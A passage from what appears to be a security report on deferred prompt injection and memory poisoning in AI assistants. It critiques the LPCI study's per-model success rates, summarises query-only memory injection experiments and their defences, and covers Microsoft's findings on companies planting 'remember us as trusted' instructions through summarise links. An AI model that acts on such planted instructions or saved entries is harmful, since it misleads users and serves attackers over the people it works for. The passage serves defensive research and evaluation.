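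Such a test would have to be large. If an immediate instruction succeeded 2% of the time and a deferred one 4%, the tester would need about 1,100 conversations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A test on older or weaker models would need fewer, because attacks on such models succeed more often, but the result might not apply to current models.

### A study of 1,700 delayed and disguised instructions

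In *Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)*, Atta, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) set out to test injected instructions that stay in memory, stored documents or tool outputs until some condition activates them. By June 2025, they had run about 1,700 cases on five models. They sorted these into cases where the model blocked the instruction, cases where it carried it out, and ambiguous cases, which they called warnings.

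ChatGPT carried out 15% of the instructions, Claude 32%, Mixtral and LLaMA3 49% each, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 71%. These figures are weak evidence about the effect of delay, because the cases also included disguised instructions, false claims about roles and malicious tools. Atta and colleagues do not report the results for delayed instructions separately, and they had no matching set of immediate ones. A high rate could therefore come entirely from the other techniques.

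The numbers themselves also need caution:

- The study says that 43% of test cases succeeded. This is the average of the five models' rates, which gives Gemini's 96 cases as much weight as the 400 or so for each other model. The actual share is 646 of 1,701, or 38%.
- The abstract gives the highest rate as 49%, although Gemini's was 71%.
- The text says that Gemini blocked 0.5% of attacks, but the table of results says 2.08%. The 0.5% belongs to LLaMA3.
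- Ambiguous cases count as passes for Claude, LLaMA3 and Gemini but not for Mixtral. Counted the same way, Mixtral's pass rate would be 51% instead of 4%.
- Atta and colleagues report that their own proposed defences blocked 84.94% of the attacks. This is exactly the rate at which ChatGPT blocked them without those defences, and the study does not explain the match.

The study is reasonable evidence that several mid-2025 models would sometimes act on planted instructions. It cannot show whether delaying those instructions made them more likely to succeed, or by how much. The recordings by Nassi and colleagues and by SafeBreach give no success rates, but they are better evidence about delay because they show the action failing in one turn and succeeding in another.

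### Experiments with poisoned memory

Researchers have measured delay across sessions more carefully, because long-term memory makes the attack's two stages easy to separate. The attacker first gets a false or malicious entry into the memory store, then gets the assistant to act on it later.

In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested agents that kept past questions and answers in a store shared by all users and looked up similar examples when a new question came in. The attacker, an ordinary user who could only send questions, tried to leave entries that would mislead the agent when another user later asked about a particular subject, such as one patient in a set of medical records. On average, the malicious entries got into memory more than 95% of the time, and the later attack succeeded more than 70% of the time.

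A later user's question triggers this attack, so the attacker's instruction is conditional and may wait for days. A rule that checked only the later conversation would find only that user's question and the agent's own memory. In Gemini, by contrast, each user has a separate memory, and the attacker has to get text in through a document or message.

The memory store in these experiments also made the attack easier. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) repeated the attack on agents for medical records and found it much less effective when the store already contained many legitimate entries. The agent then often retrieved a genuine example instead of a malicious one. A new account with an almost empty memory may therefore be at greater risk than one used for years.

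When the agent retrieves the malicious entry, current defences have to detect it or trace its source. The entry is harder for a classifier to detect than an invitation, because a saved preference, such as a favourite supplier, can be a short, ordinary statement with no instruction in it. Only its source shows that the user never expressed that preference.

### From demonstrations to real use

Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far on Gemini, ChatGPT, Copilot and Now Assist, using their own accounts or test systems, and reported them to the vendors. The attacks show that these techniques can work, but there is less evidence that anyone has used them against real users.

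In *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (February 2026), Microsoft's security researchers report one form of memory poisoning in ordinary commercial use. They examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The companies' web pages had buttons that offered to summarise the page with an assistant. The link behind the button also asked the assistant to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend.

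These were businesses promoting themselves, not criminals trying to open windows or steal documents. Microsoft's figures count attempts, so they do not measure how often an assistant saved the entry or later changed its advice because of it.

The companies' prompts resemble deferred instructions because they affect later conversations. But the request to save the entry takes effect immediately (*k* = 0). A turn-scoped rule would miss it because it arrives in the user's own message, not because of any delay. The same is true of the Copilot attack that Varonis reported.

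The available evidence suggests that deferred tool calls have been used only in demonstrations. MITRE rates the technique "Demonstrated", one step below "Realized", the rating for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents. SafeBreach knew of no use of its own technique outside its tests.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none have happened, because vendors hold the logs and seldom publish them. A deferred attack is also hard to recognise afterwards, since the action follows a harmless message from the user and the text that caused it may be several turns or sessions older. An investigator who looks only at the turn in which the window opened would see the user's message and a tool call, and could easily blame the call on a mistake by the assistant.
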